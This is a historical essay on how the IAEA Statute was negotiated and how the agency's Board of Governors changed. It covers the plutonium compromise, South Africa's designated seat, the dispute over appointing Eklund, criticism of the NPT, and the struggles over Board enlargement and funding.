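Thailand proposed that any state should be able to ask for safeguards on its own nuclear activities, even if the agency had not helped with them. Fischer says the United States had obviously inspired the idea. The more cynical delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer for inspection. A committee did not bother to write a rule about who would pay for such inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the NPT, so one of the most important amendments from a developing state greatly expanded inspection.

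### The compromise on Article XII

The worst dispute was about plutonium. The draft Article XII let the agency "decide on the use" of all the plutonium a country recovered from fuel under safeguards. The country would have to deposit the plutonium with the agency, except for what the agency let it keep.

Bhabha said he would oppose this categorically. A country might come to depend on nuclear electricity after the agency had helped only with the first steps, and the agency would still control its fuel. The "23 gentlemen in Vienna", as he called the Board, could then dominate the states that received aid.

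American and Indian delegates negotiated throughout the conference, but the Americans, with Dulles's backing, barely changed their position. On 19 October, when the conference was due to vote on the article, the Soviet Union sided with India. Goldschmidt feared that the vote would end in deadlock or a narrow American victory. He and August Lindt, the Swiss delegate, offered a compromise.

The American delegation asked for 48 hours and consulted Dulles and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Talks continued throughout Sunday, 21 October. The Canadians favoured the compromise and the British were reluctant, but both accepted it, as did the Americans. India agreed that night, and the next day the conference adopted Article XII with one abstention.

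Under the final Statute, a country can keep the plutonium it needs for research or for reactors "existing or under construction". The country decides which of these uses its energy programme needs, though the agency can insist that they are peaceful. The country has to deposit only the excess, which the agency must return promptly if the country later needs it for the same kind of use.

India got less on its other objections. Plutonium that a country keeps remains under "continuing Agency safeguards", so inspection can still pass from one generation of material to the next. Natural uranium also stayed under safeguards. In Washington, however, India had secured a phrase that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". Without it, a small amount of agency help might have let inspectors claim the right to examine much more of a country's nuclear industry.

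Bhabha also stopped pressing his proposal to deny aid to countries with military programmes. Goldschmidt describes this as a gesture of thanks for the French and Swiss help. It may also have suited France because the French had decided in 1952 to build large reactors to produce plutonium, and Bhabha's rule could have caused them trouble if they went on to make a bomb.

### Who was allowed to join

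Article IV of the Statute bases the agency on the "sovereign equality of all its members", but only states that belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies could become founding members. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, this rule excluded the People's Republic of China, North Korea, East Germany, Mongolia and North Vietnam.

Fischer notes that the United States commonly used this formula to exclude the People's Republic of China and East Germany. The rival Republic of China government on Taiwan then held China's seat at the UN and also represented China in the IAEA.

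The dispute over Beijing's participation began before the Statute was drafted. In early 1954, Molotov wanted the People's Republic of China to be one of five powers in the atomic talks, but Dulles refused to attend any conference that treated it as having a special responsibility for world peace. In Washington in 1956, the twelve negotiating states voted nine to three against a Soviet proposal to give the People's Republic a Board seat, with India and Czechoslovakia supporting the Soviet Union. The same three governments argued in New York that only the People's Republic could represent China, and lost again.

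An excluded state could apply later, but it needed the support of both the Board and the General Conference. The Soviet Union and its allies raised the question of China's representation at every General Conference, and each time the United States found enough votes to block them. The Board changed its position only in 1971, after the UN General Assembly had done so, and China did not decide to join until 1983. The agency had promised to consider the needs of under-developed areas, but for its first quarter-century it did not include the government of the world's most populous developing country.

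### Was it a Cold War story?

In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) wrote that the most important thing about the negotiations was that they had succeeded, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on something as vital as atomic energy. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* takes a similar view and calls the speed of the negotiations "an incredible feat".

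Wadsworth's report supports this up to a point. He found the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, cooperative from the outset. Zarubin sometimes suggested compromises, and he proposed a final vote on the whole Statute so that the twelve could announce a unanimous result. But Wadsworth also thought cooperation had been easy because the Statute required little of either superpower. Neither had to accept inspections, contribute nuclear material, or put its existing agreements with other countries under the agency's supervision.

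Roehrlich disagrees with the emphasis on rivalry between East and West. She argues that uranium producers and the future recipients of aid often faced each other as rival blocs, while the superpowers at times understood each other strikingly well. The early complaints at the UN and the argument over Board seats fit her account. Wadsworth describes Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Portugal and South Africa as a group of uranium and thorium producers who insisted on protecting their position, while India and the Soviet Union wanted geography to count for more.

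Bechhoefer's earlier work also supports Roehrlich. In 1957, he and Stein wrote that states with neither nuclear skills nor uranium had suggested many of the changes made at the conference. He and Roehrlich therefore differ partly in which part of the negotiations they emphasise.

The blocs were not clear-cut, though. Brazil was both a producer and a developing country that wanted aid. India found a partial ally in France, which also opposed safeguards on natural uranium and resented earlier American attempts to stop it from getting the bomb. The nine-to-three votes in Washington seem to follow Cold War lines, with India on the Soviet side. Roehrlich's account fits the UN debates and the Board better than the fight over Article XII.

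The Soviet Union supported India and other developing states against safeguards, as David Holloway stresses, but not consistently. In October 1955, it called for a staff of inspectors to check how states used the agency's material, although it also wanted the agency to respect their sovereignty. A year later, it didn't state its position on Article XII until the day the vote was planned for.

Soviet support for developing states was also weaker on budget questions. In Washington, the Soviet Union proposed a ceiling on the agency's budget and a limit of 15 per cent on any one country's contribution. In New York, it tried to raise the majority needed to approve the budget from two-thirds to three-quarters. Wadsworth thought the original Soviet proposals would have produced an agency that did very little. Such an agency would have carried out fewer inspections, but it would also have given less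 help to the countries the Soviet Union was supporting.

### Wording, money and votes

According to the Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, a summary of Roehrlich's article, the agency was the first major international organisation whose formation developing countries influenced considerably. Their influence is easiest to see in the wording of Article III of the Statute, under which the agency is to provide materials, services and equipment "with due consideration for the needs of the under-developed areas of the world". The agency must also bear their "special needs" in mind when it allocates its resources.

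Another clause in Article III forbids the agency from attaching "political, economic, military, or other conditions" to aid if they are "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute". The agency could not, for example, make a country join a military alliance in return for a reactor. But it could still require safeguards, because they are among the Statute's own provisions.

Article III also requires the agency to observe "the sovereign rights of States". The Soviet Union had asked for similar wording in Washington, and the Americans saw this as a way to limit the agency severely. The final version makes sovereignty subject to the Statute and to the agreements states sign with the agency, so a government cannot simply cite sovereignty to refuse inspections it has already accepted.

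None of these clauses guarantees any particular amount of help. Wadsworth told Dulles that the only specific commitment a state made by joining was to pay its small share of the administrative budget. Under the Statute, this budget covered the agency's staff, meetings and inspections, and every member had to contribute to it. Equipment and nuclear material went into a separate category, which the agency would fund by charging recipients or from voluntary contributions. Brazil added a clause letting the agency help countries look for outside finance, but the agency itself would accept no financial responsibility for their projects, so most material aid depended on voluntary contributions.

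The gains in power were also limited. The General Conference could now discuss and recommend more, and Bechhoefer and Stein expected the Board to take its recommendations very seriously. But Fischer writes that in the agency's first forty years the Conference never sent a budget back to the Board. The Board kept almost all authority over safeguards.

Developing states got more places on the Board than the first draft would have given them. This did not worry Wadsworth, who expected at least 13 of the 23 members to side with the United States on important questions. His 13 included Brazil, three other Latin American states and South Africa.

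## How did South Africa come to hold the African seat on the Board?

South Africa got its seat through Article VI of the Statute, which reserved a place on the Board for the most advanced atomic state in each region. Its diplomats made sure that a country could qualify as advanced by producing uranium. India helped them, although it was one of South Africa's fiercest critics at the United Nations.

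### Uranium from the gold mines

During the Second World War, American officials asked the South African prime minister, Jan Smuts, to look for uranium. By 1948, surveys had found it in almost every gold mine on the Witwatersrand, the ridge around Johannesburg. The mining companies were already digging up the ore for its gold, so the country mainly needed plants to extract the uranium. The government created an Atomic Energy Board in 1948 to oversee the industry.

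The United States and Britain provided technical support, steel and other scarce materials. Commercial production began in 1952, four more plants opened in 1953, and by 1959, 26 mines were feeding 17 plants. The historian Gabrielle Hecht (2009), in *Africa and the Nuclear World*, puts the American and British contracts at about 10,000 tons. All the uranium went to Western weapons programmes, and the American contract did not require safeguards.

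South Africa also gained expertise. Metallurgists from the three countries worked together on separating uranium from gold, and in 1957 the United States agreed to supply a research reactor, SAFARI-1, with highly enriched fuel.

This trade brought South Africa into the first negotiating group in late 1954, as one of the agency's likely suppliers. But South Africa never meant to give the agency any uranium, as Donald Sole, the diplomat who did most of its lobbying, admits in the IAEA's volume of memoirs. He and his colleagues also doubted that the agency would ever have the money to buy any. They kept quiet because they did not want to endanger their seat on the Board.

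The Statute came at a good time for South Africa. A few years later, the United States had found enough uranium at home and told its foreign suppliers that it would stop buying, though it spread the remaining South African deliveries out until 1967 to lessen the effect. If South Africa had been negotiating for a Board seat in 1960, its uranium would have given it a weaker case.

### An understanding with India

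Sole headed South Africa's mission to the UN and was deputy leader of its delegation at the 1956 Washington talks. The ambassador was busy with other duties and left most of the negotiating to him. His government sent no scientific expert, so Sole, who had studied physics for one year at university, had to teach himself the subject. His main aim was a seat on the Board.

Sole thought the Americans treated South Africa as "almost expendable" while showing special interest in India. He feared that they would sacrifice the South African seat, so he cultivated Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme. The friendship was unlikely, because India had complained to the UN in 1946 about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin and had cut off trade with it. But Sole already knew Bhabha's deputy from Commonwealth meetings in New York, and the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt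 helped him understand Bhabha.

According to Sole, the formula for the Board was largely Bhabha's initiative and followed a tentative agreement with the South Africans. The formula reserved a seat for the most advanced country in each region and made South Asia a separate region, where India had no serious rival. Sole contributed the words "including the production of source materials", which strengthened South Africa's claim to the seat for Africa and the Middle East.

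Sole wrote this forty years later and was proud of the result, so he may exaggerate his part in it. But the bargain makes sense, because the formula gave something to both the uranium producers and India, which wanted geography to count.

Goldschmidt, in the same IAEA volume, calls the Board the most difficult question of the Washington negotiations. He adds that earlier UN agencies had promised "equitable geographical distribution", but the IAEA was the first whose statute listed the regions by name.

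### Twenty-three seats

The original Article VI filled the Board in four steps:

1. The outgoing Board designated the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials".
2. It then applied the same test within each region that the first five did not cover. The Statute listed eight regions: two in the Americas (North and Latin), two in Europe (Western and Eastern), one that joined Africa to the Middle East, and three further east (South Asia, the Far East, and South East Asia with the Pacific).
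3. It designated two of four "other producers" of source materials (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal) and one supplier of technical assistance. None of these could hold the same kind of seat two years running.
4. The General Conference elected ten more members, including at least one from every region except North America.

In 1957 the five leading states were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. They came from three of the eight regions (North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe), so each of the other five needed a designated member. The Board therefore had 5 + (8 − 3) + 2 + 1 + 10 = 23 members.

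| How the seat was filled | Seats | Members of the first Board, 1957–58 |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced in the world | 5 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| Most advanced in a remaining region | 5 | Brazil (Latin America), South Africa (Africa and the Middle East), India (South Asia), Australia (South East Asia and the Pacific), Japan (Far East) |
| Other producers of source materials | 2 | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
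| Supplier of technical assistance | 1 | Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | 10 | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

The total could change. If Japan had overtaken Canada, for example, the top five would have covered four regions, and the Board would have had 22 members.

The ten states in the first two rows had the best seats, because the Board could renew their one-year terms for as long as they remained the most advanced in atomic technology. Elected members normally served two years and then had to stand down for at least a term. The four producers alternated in pairs, and Belgium and Poland followed Czechoslovakia and Portugal.

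There was no outgoing Board to designate members of the first Board, so a Preparatory Commission of 18 states did so. The Statute gave 12 of the Commission's places to the governments that had met in Washington, including South Africa's. The states that had written the formula therefore held a majority on the body that applied it, and most of them designated themselves.

### Six words about uranium

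South Africa needed Sole's six words because it had very little nuclear science. Until 1959 its Atomic Energy Board dealt mostly with selling uranium and regulating radioactive materials. The cabinet approved a research programme only in September of that year, when the country still had no scientists with proper academic training in nuclear physics. SAFARI-1, its first reactor, did not start up until 1965.

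If only reactors and research had counted, South Africa would have found it much harder to prove that it led the region. Israel had set up an atomic energy commission in 1952 and had good physicists, so it could have made a serious rival claim. Because uranium production also counted, South Africa was far ahead of every other member in the region.

The formula also compared only member states, and in 1957 most of Africa was still under colonial rule. The Belgian Congo had supplied most of the uranium for the first American reactors and enrichment plants, but its mines helped Belgium get a place on the list of producers. Belgium's representative in Washington, Pierre Ryckmans, had been governor of the Congo. Belgium stayed on the list even after the Congo became independent in 1960.

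South Africa had almost no chance of winning an elected seat. It would have needed votes from the General Conference, and the other members from its region were mostly Arab states and newly independent African ones. Sole writes that any conference of the whole UN membership brought pressure on South Africa as "a pariah State". Roehrlich, who has worked in the South African archives, also concludes that its isolation at the UN ruled out an elected seat. Even if it had won, the seat would have lasted only two years.

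The New York conference in the autumn of 1956 was dangerous for South Africa because states outside the drafting group could now propose changes to the formula. But the twelve drafters stood by their text, and Sole kept the seat with the formula unchanged. The Soviet Union criticised apartheid in public but still defended the draft, and Sole found that Soviet diplomats kept to what they had agreed in private.

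Soon after the conference, South Africa's foreign minister decided to confront the UN over its criticism of his country. He left only a first secretary in charge of the New York mission and sent Sole to open a new one in Vienna. South Africa was pulling back from the UN just as it gained a privileged position in the IAEA.

Sole also wanted a South African in a key post on the agency's staff, and recommended letting David Fischer, then at the Washington embassy, join the secretariat. Fischer later resigned from the South African foreign service and rose to Assistant Director General. Sole's superiors never quite forgave him for losing one of their most promising officers.

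Sole thought the formula "in effect guaranteed" South Africa a permanent seat. But the Statute set no test for which state was most advanced, and it left the decision to a majority of the outgoing Board. Sole admits he did not foresee how a hostile majority could use this power, and in 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt.

### When does uranium count as nuclear?

In *Negotiating Global Nuclearities* (2006), Hecht uses South Africa's early years in the agency to develop what she calls "nuclearity", the degree to which people count a country, technology or material as nuclear. She argues that nuclearity is "a spectrum, not an on-off condition", and that where something falls on it depends on politics as well as physics.

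Some of Hecht's clearest examples come from mining. According to Hecht, a 1995 US government report listed no nuclear activities in Gabon, Niger or Namibia, although the three countries produced over a quarter of the world's uranium that year. Uranium miners in France and the United States breathed the same radioactive gas, radon, but the two countries treated their mines differently. In the 1950s and 1960s, France's atomic energy commission monitored radiation in its own uranium mines with the same equipment it used at reactors. The US Atomic Energy Commission refused to regulate American mines as nuclear workplaces and left them to state regulators and other federal agencies, none of which had enough expertise or authority to enforce standards.

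Governments with uranium to sell have also argued about the label. Wellerstein (2012), reviewing Hecht's book on African uranium in *Nuclear Others*, highlights a disagreement between two presidents. Omar Bongo of Gabon called uranium an ordinary commodity whose producers should set the price, as oil producers did. Hamani Diori of Niger also wanted producers to set the price, but he said uranium was exceptional because of its link to nuclear technology and that the price should reflect this.

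Hecht argues that governments at the IAEA treated uranium ore as nuclear when they allocated seats, but much less so when they wrote the controls. Sole was involved both times. In 1956 he made uranium production part of the test for atomic leadership. Later, as South Africa's governor in Vienna, he fought a proposal to start safeguards on uranium at the ore stage.

The Americans, with Soviet support, argued for this proposal for a long time. Taken literally, it would have sent inspectors into South Africa's gold mines. Sole opposed it completely and became the recognised leader of a group on the Board that also included India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil. The group objected that the nuclear powers wanted strict safeguards for everyone else and none on their own peaceful plants. By the mid-1960s, the agency's rules excluded mines and ore-processing plants from inspection.

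South African officials also played down the dangers inside the mines. In 1956, the year of the Washington talks, American experts measured radon in the South African mines and found average levels well below those in American mines, though slightly above international limits. One of them, Roy Albert, recommended a more detailed follow-up study of miners' health. As Hecht recounts, South African scientists dismissed this and concluded that the radioactivity was not a health hazard.

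Sole's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a country can be good at producing uranium even if its ore needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. It also makes technical sense to watch ore less closely. The IAEA now treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb, while the figure for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so inspectors with limited time should start with the plutonium.

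A technical reason for the seat is harder to find. Extracting uranium from gold ore takes skilled chemists, but it doesn't show that a country can design a reactor. Uranium counted towards a seat mainly because the American and British weapons programmes needed it, and because the producers were already taking part in the negotiations when diplomats wrote the formula. Here Hecht's explanation seems right.

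Wellerstein objects that "nuclearity" is new jargon for something people who study nuclear matters already knew. This is fair, since arguments about whether a reactor is uniquely dangerous or just another way to boil water go back at least to the early 1970s. But he also thinks the word is useful, because it reminds historians that people created the category of nuclear things. Hecht does not claim that people can make the category mean anything they like, and she writes that enough bombs really could destroy the planet and that radiation does cause cancer.

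### Was it a technical agency?

South African delegates regularly defended their country's place in the agency by saying that the agency was a technical body, where arguments about apartheid did not belong. Hecht argues that this separation between technical matters and politics existed only in how people talked about the agency, and never in how it worked. She sees the agency's rules as the result of a continuing negotiation between two ideas of world order: a hierarchy led by the superpowers and a more decentralised world inspired by decolonisation.

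Article VI fits this description well. The five seats for the world's leading states followed the hierarchy, while the regional seats gave places to countries far from either superpower. South Africa, an ally of the West and a target of the movement against colonialism, received one of these regional seats.

Sole's memoir contains evidence for both sides. He calls the IAEA "highly technical" but the question of safeguards "highly political", because any inspection reduces a state's sovereignty. He was struck that diplomats rather than scientists did almost all the top-level negotiating over the Statute, with Bhabha the one notable exception. Most of the Board's first governors were also diplomats. The first Director General, Sterling Cole, was an American political appointee who knew little about nuclear energy. The superpowers had each picked one of the Board's first two chairmen.

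The best evidence for Sole's view is his year as chairman, which suggests that governments that disagreed about almost everything else could do practical work together under a South African. The Board elected him unanimously in 1959, and he tried to settle matters by consensus instead of by votes. He insisted on seeing every paper before the secretariat sent it out, and helped to rewrite the important ones so that members could agree on them. This annoyed Cole and the American delegation, which was used to winning votes with the Western majority. But Sole says that it shortened debates and reduced ideological quarrels, and the Americans and the Soviets liked the results enough to ask him separately whether he would serve again.

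Even so, the South African seat wasn't a technical matter, because choosing the "most advanced" country in the region rewarded South Africa's lead regardless of its causes. In its official history of 1979, which Hecht quotes at length in *Being Nuclear*, the Atomic Energy Board boasted that South Africa was "far ahead of the rest of the Continent" in exploiting its minerals. That lead partly reflected who ruled Africa and who could get a scientific education there. Under apartheid, a separate school system known as "Bantu education" aimed to keep black South Africans out of science and technology.

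Sole did not serve a second term as chairman. The Board's rules did not allow a chairman to serve twice in a row unless every member agreed to an exception. Every governor was willing except India's, who had to consult his government, which refused. Sole believed that Bhabha would have consented, but India's foreign ministry had made the decision without asking him.

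## How did newly independent states change the agency after 1957?

Newly independent states helped give developing countries a majority in the General Conference and pushed the Board to grow from 23 seats to 34. But they never controlled the Board, which kept most of the agency's power, including the choice of Director General. In early 1977, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia had 60 of the agency's 109 members but only 15 of the 34 Board seats, according to a table in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1977).

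### The first African seats

Africa and the Middle East, which the Statute treated as one region, put forward two candidates for the first Board election in 1957. Egypt won a seat and Morocco lost. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's membership based on the agency's archives, quotes South Africa's delegation on why this caused trouble. The twelve governments that drafted the Statute had an unwritten understanding that Latin America would get two of the three elected seats that belonged to no region, and Africa and the Middle East would get the third, but not every government felt bound by it.

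In 1960, the Conference asked the Board to find a way to improve the region's representation. South Africa proposed adding two elected seats. It held a designated seat, so it would lose nothing, and it may have hoped to take some pressure off its own position. Argentina wanted two designated seats instead, one of them for Latin America. The Soviet Union thought the West had an "automatic voting majority" and wanted to divide the whole Board equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries.

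Iraq and Mexico took over the South African plan, and their version guaranteed three elected seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East. The Conference approved the amendment in 1961. It came into force on 20 February 1963, after two-thirds of the members had accepted it, and the Board grew from 23 to 25 seats.

Within about a week of approving the amendment, the Conference again failed to elect an African candidate. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". Britain then suggested inviting two African states to sit with the Board without a vote. Some governors complained of "second-class membership", but none voted against the idea. Ghana and Tunisia took their places in September 1962, just after another Conference had elected no African state. Congo and Morocco won seats in 1963, when the new rule required the Conference to fill three seats from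 the region. At this stage, the new states lacked the votes to win even in the Conference.

### The fight over Sigvard Eklund

The 1961 Conference also had to approve a successor to Sterling Cole, the first Director General. The Board had chosen Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist who had led reactor development at his country's atomic energy company. His rival was Sudjarwo, an Indonesian diplomat. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Emelyanov, said that eight of the Board's 23 members had voted for Sudjarwo, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1961). Canada's delegate reported a more one-sided vote on the decision to appoint Eklund, with 17 in favour, 3 against and 3 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1961).

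Eleven states asked the Board to reconsider. Tunisia and Burma both spoke for the proposal without questioning Eklund's ability. Tunisia wanted a candidate whom the Western, socialist and non-aligned countries could all accept. Burma argued that an agency meant mainly to help developing countries needed a head whom those countries supported.

Emelyanov was much harsher. He said the West had already held the post for four years, and called Eklund a representative of NATO, although Sweden was neutral. He also read out a letter from a Swede repeating an accusation that Eklund had passed a Swedish invention to a Briton. According to the letter itself, the authorities had decided not to prosecute. Emelyanov wanted to replace the Director General with a committee of three, one from each group of countries. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was demanding the same change at the United Nations.

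Developing states did not all agree. Argentina's delegate thought that the agency should appoint the best-qualified person, and that a developing country would probably need such a person at home. Canada's delegate complained that the Soviet Union and India had promised to support Sudjarwo before consulting anyone else.

Western delegates argued for Eklund on merit, but the socialist delegates had a good reply. They said that the main powers had agreed in 1957 on another Swedish scientist, Harry Brynielsson, until the United States insisted on Cole, a lawyer and politician. Brynielsson, now Sweden's delegate, spoke in favour of Eklund. But the Soviet Union's allies had their own interest in rotating the job. Poland's delegate said that a developing country should have the post next and that the socialist countries' turn "would come later".

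The Conference approved Eklund on 3 October 1961 by 46 votes to 16, with six abstentions. Three days later, Emelyanov walked out in protest before Eklund took the oath, according to an IAEA catalogue card for film of the ceremony. Poland had warned that the agency would disintegrate under a Director General who lacked unanimous support, but Eklund stayed for twenty years and, according to the IAEA's *In Memoriam*, was reappointed four times. The agency's first Director General from a developing state, Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt, took office in 1997.

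### "Nuclear apartheid"

The NPT divides its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their weapons for the time being. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Only the other members are barred from acquiring a bomb and must accept full inspection. Reyes notes that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote identical drafts of the treaty and presented them to the other negotiators as more or less settled.

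Critics called this "nuclear apartheid" because it gave states different rights according to a category they could not leave. The phrase is best known from *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, an essay that Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, published in 1998, soon after India tested five nuclear devices. He argued that if nuclear weapons made the five powers safer, India had the same right to that safety. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, used the phrase at the UN in 2005 to defend his country's enrichment programme. Both men were defending their own nuclear programmes, but the complaint was older and more widely shared. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, Tanzania and Zambia were among the four states that voted against it, and India was among the 21 that abstained.

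The treaty's defenders replied that states without the bomb would also be safer if their neighbours could not build one. They added that the treaty protected the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, a provision many of those states had insisted on, and obliged all members, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. To answer the complaint about inspections, the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open their civilian plants to the agency, although they could exclude anything connected with national security.

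The word "apartheid" is misleading in some ways. Governments chose to join the treaty and can leave with three months' notice, and one of the five privileged states, China, was poor and had suffered from Western imperialism. But the disarmament promise had no deadline, and the states without weapons lost much of their leverage when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The defenders' argument about neighbours is a strong case for stopping the spread of the bomb, but not for letting five states keep it.

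### Did Europe inspect itself?

Euratom, founded by six Western European states, gave critics another example of unequal treatment. In 1958, the United States agreed to supply it with reactors and fuel and to let Euratom's own inspectors check how members used them. Eisenhower and Dulles wanted a more united Western Europe and were willing to trust its new institutions.

Cole fought the arrangement because he thought it undermined one of the agency's main purposes. He also thought other regions would soon ask for the same privilege, perhaps through a "Latinatom". Eisenhower's government went ahead despite his objections.

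"Self-inspection" was slightly unfair, because Euratom's inspectors worked for a commission above the national governments, so West German officials were not simply checking West German plants. But the six members were close partners, and one of them, France, was building a bomb. By contrast, a developing state that received a reactor through the IAEA had to admit inspectors from an agency in which its rivals also had a say.

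The NPT reduced this difference without removing it. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA inspects the nuclear material of Euratom members without nuclear weapons, but works alongside Euratom and uses Euratom's findings. Cole's prediction came partly true. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, and the IAEA inspects alongside it too.

### A larger Board, and more permanent seats

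The NPT gave the agency far more to inspect. In 1968, a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons asked for more developing countries on the Board. By February 1970, a special committee had eight rival plans to consider. Pakistan argued that only the nuclear powers, if anyone, deserved permanent seats. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted twelve of 31 seats for Asia and Africa. Belgium wanted installed nuclear power to count in allocating seats. The American delegate admitted that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members".

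The Conference eventually voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, for a plan that had begun as an Italian proposal. The plan came into force on 1 June 1973, enlarging the Board from 25 seats to 34 and increasing the number of elected seats from 12 to 22. Africa became a region of its own with four guaranteed elected seats, while the Middle East joined South Asia.

The industrial countries also gained from the amendment. It abolished the three special seats for other uranium producers and suppliers of assistance, but raised the number of seats for the world's most advanced states from five to nine. Italy and West Germany then obtained designated seats. As a result, the number of states that the Board could keep reappointing indefinitely rose from ten to twelve.

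Nigeria's delegate later complained about how the new Board seats had been shared out. He said that since 1963 Latin America had gained two member states and two seats, while Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had gained 16 member states and only three seats.

### Why did the 1977 proposal fail?

In 1977, Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats to the Board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. This would have raised the total from 34 seats to 39. They also wanted to let elected members serve consecutive terms, as designated members could.

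They based their argument mostly on the share of each region's members that sat on the Board. This was about 21 per cent for Africa and 23 per cent for the Middle East and South Asia, compared with more than 30 per cent for every other region. Nigeria's delegate said that the two regions would still have the lowest shares after the change. This was an exaggeration, because Africa would have had 33 per cent and Latin America about 32, but the two regions did have the lowest shares at the time.

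The US delegate, quoted in the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (1978), answered that the Board should reflect nuclear technology and financial support as well as the number of countries. Fourteen Board members from North America and Europe paid more than 80 per cent of members' compulsory contributions. Bangladesh's delegate replied that no Western democracy would distribute votes according to wealth.

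The American list of nuclear achievements included producing uranium, which made it easy for Niger to respond. Niger's delegate said it would be absurd if regions that included the main uranium producers could not make themselves heard. South Africa had used almost the same argument to obtain its seat in 1956.

The Soviet Union agreed with the United States. Its delegate thought that a larger Board would be less efficient and that further demands would follow. He also saw a contradiction in asking for more seats while letting the same countries hold them repeatedly. This was a fair objection to allowing repeated terms, but not to adding seats.

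Delegates also disagreed about whether the agency was political. Zaire and Belgium both called it a technical organisation, but Zaire concluded that the agency should accept the proposal, while Belgium concluded that it should wait. The Philippine delegate pointed out that the agency's members were states, not research institutes. Roehrlich, quoted by Reyes, observes that people at the agency often called something political when they simply disagreed with it.

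The sponsors needed two-thirds of the Conference's votes. North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe had 36 of the 109 members, almost enough to block an amendment if they all voted together. The sponsors therefore sought a consensus, which gave their opponents even more power to delay. The Conference asked the Board to give the question "further consideration", and nobody put the proposal to a vote. In 1978, the sponsors reduced their request from five seats to two, but still found no consensus. Senegal's delegate reminded those who insisted on unanimity that the Conference had adopted the previous amendment by a majority vote.

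In 1985, Belgium's governor was more open about the stakes, saying that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", the share of Board seats that lets a minority defeat decisions requiring a two-thirds majority. Efficiency was probably a real concern, but the dispute was also about who could block the Board's decisions.

### One quick amendment and one stalled one

In June 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to create a designated seat for China, a nuclear power that had just joined the agency. The Conference approved the amendment that year. China took its seat at once, bringing the Board from 34 members to 35, although Mayhew dates the amendment's entry into force to 1990. By 1984, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had been asking for more seats for seven years, but their requests had raised fears about efficiency that China's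 seat evidently did not.

Over the next fifteen years, governments proposed Boards of 38, 41 and 44 members. A working group tested six ways to share out the seats, including by population, nuclear power and budget contributions, and concluded in 1988 that no single measure was enough. In 1999, the Conference approved a plan, based on a Japanese proposal, to expand the Board from 35 seats to 43 by adding five designated seats and three elected ones. Most of the new seats would therefore go to technologically advanced states, although the campaign had begun as a demand for elected seats.

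| Change | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Statute | 13 | 10 | 23 | In force 1957 |
| 1961 amendment | 13 | 12 | 25 | In force 1963 |
| 1970 amendment | 12 | 22 | 34 | In force 1973 |
| 1977 proposal | 12 | 27 | 39 | Never adopted |
| Seat for China | 13 | 22 | 35 | In use from 1984 |
| 1999 amendment | 18 | 25 | 43 | Not in force |

The 1999 amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members. By July 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted it. That threshold rises as the agency admits new members; in 2007 it was 96. On average, fewer than two states a year have accepted the amendment. At that rate, it would take another quarter of a century to reach the threshold, even if no more states joined the agency.

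A second obstacle is that the Board and the Conference must each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. Arab states did not want the list to place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a peace settlement. The high threshold gives them, and others with similar objections, a good chance of blocking the list, and none has been adopted.

States without a region cannot stand for an elected seat on the Board. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join a region. Just before the 2025 Conference, it announced that it would run for the Far East's seat anyway, against the Philippines, and the Far East group then agreed to admit it. Twelve member states still have no region. The Board now seats about 19 per cent of the agency's members, compared with 38 per cent in 1957.

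### Who pays for inspections, and who pays for aid?

Members have to pay for inspections but mostly choose how much to give for technical assistance, so a rich state can cut its aid if it wants to.

For 1978, the agency set a target of $7.5 million in voluntary contributions for technical assistance. By the evening of 28 September 1977, members had pledged about $4.6 million, or 62 per cent. The Philippine delegate said that the safeguards budget had grown tenfold from $1.7 million in 1970, which would make it about $17 million. He blamed the influence of industrial countries on the Board and said that inspectors worked mainly in developing countries.

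The second claim was becoming less true, because the NPT was bringing the large nuclear industries of West Germany and Japan under inspection. These inspections also explain much of the growth in spending. Poorer members did not pay their full share of safeguards costs, because a special formula had limited their contributions since 1971.

In the early 2020s, the agency spent very roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards and asked for about €90 million in voluntary contributions for technical cooperation, as technical assistance is now called. Spending on safeguards was a bit under twice the aid target, down from more than twice in the late 1970s. Aid has kept up better than critics feared, but donors still have no legal duty to pay.

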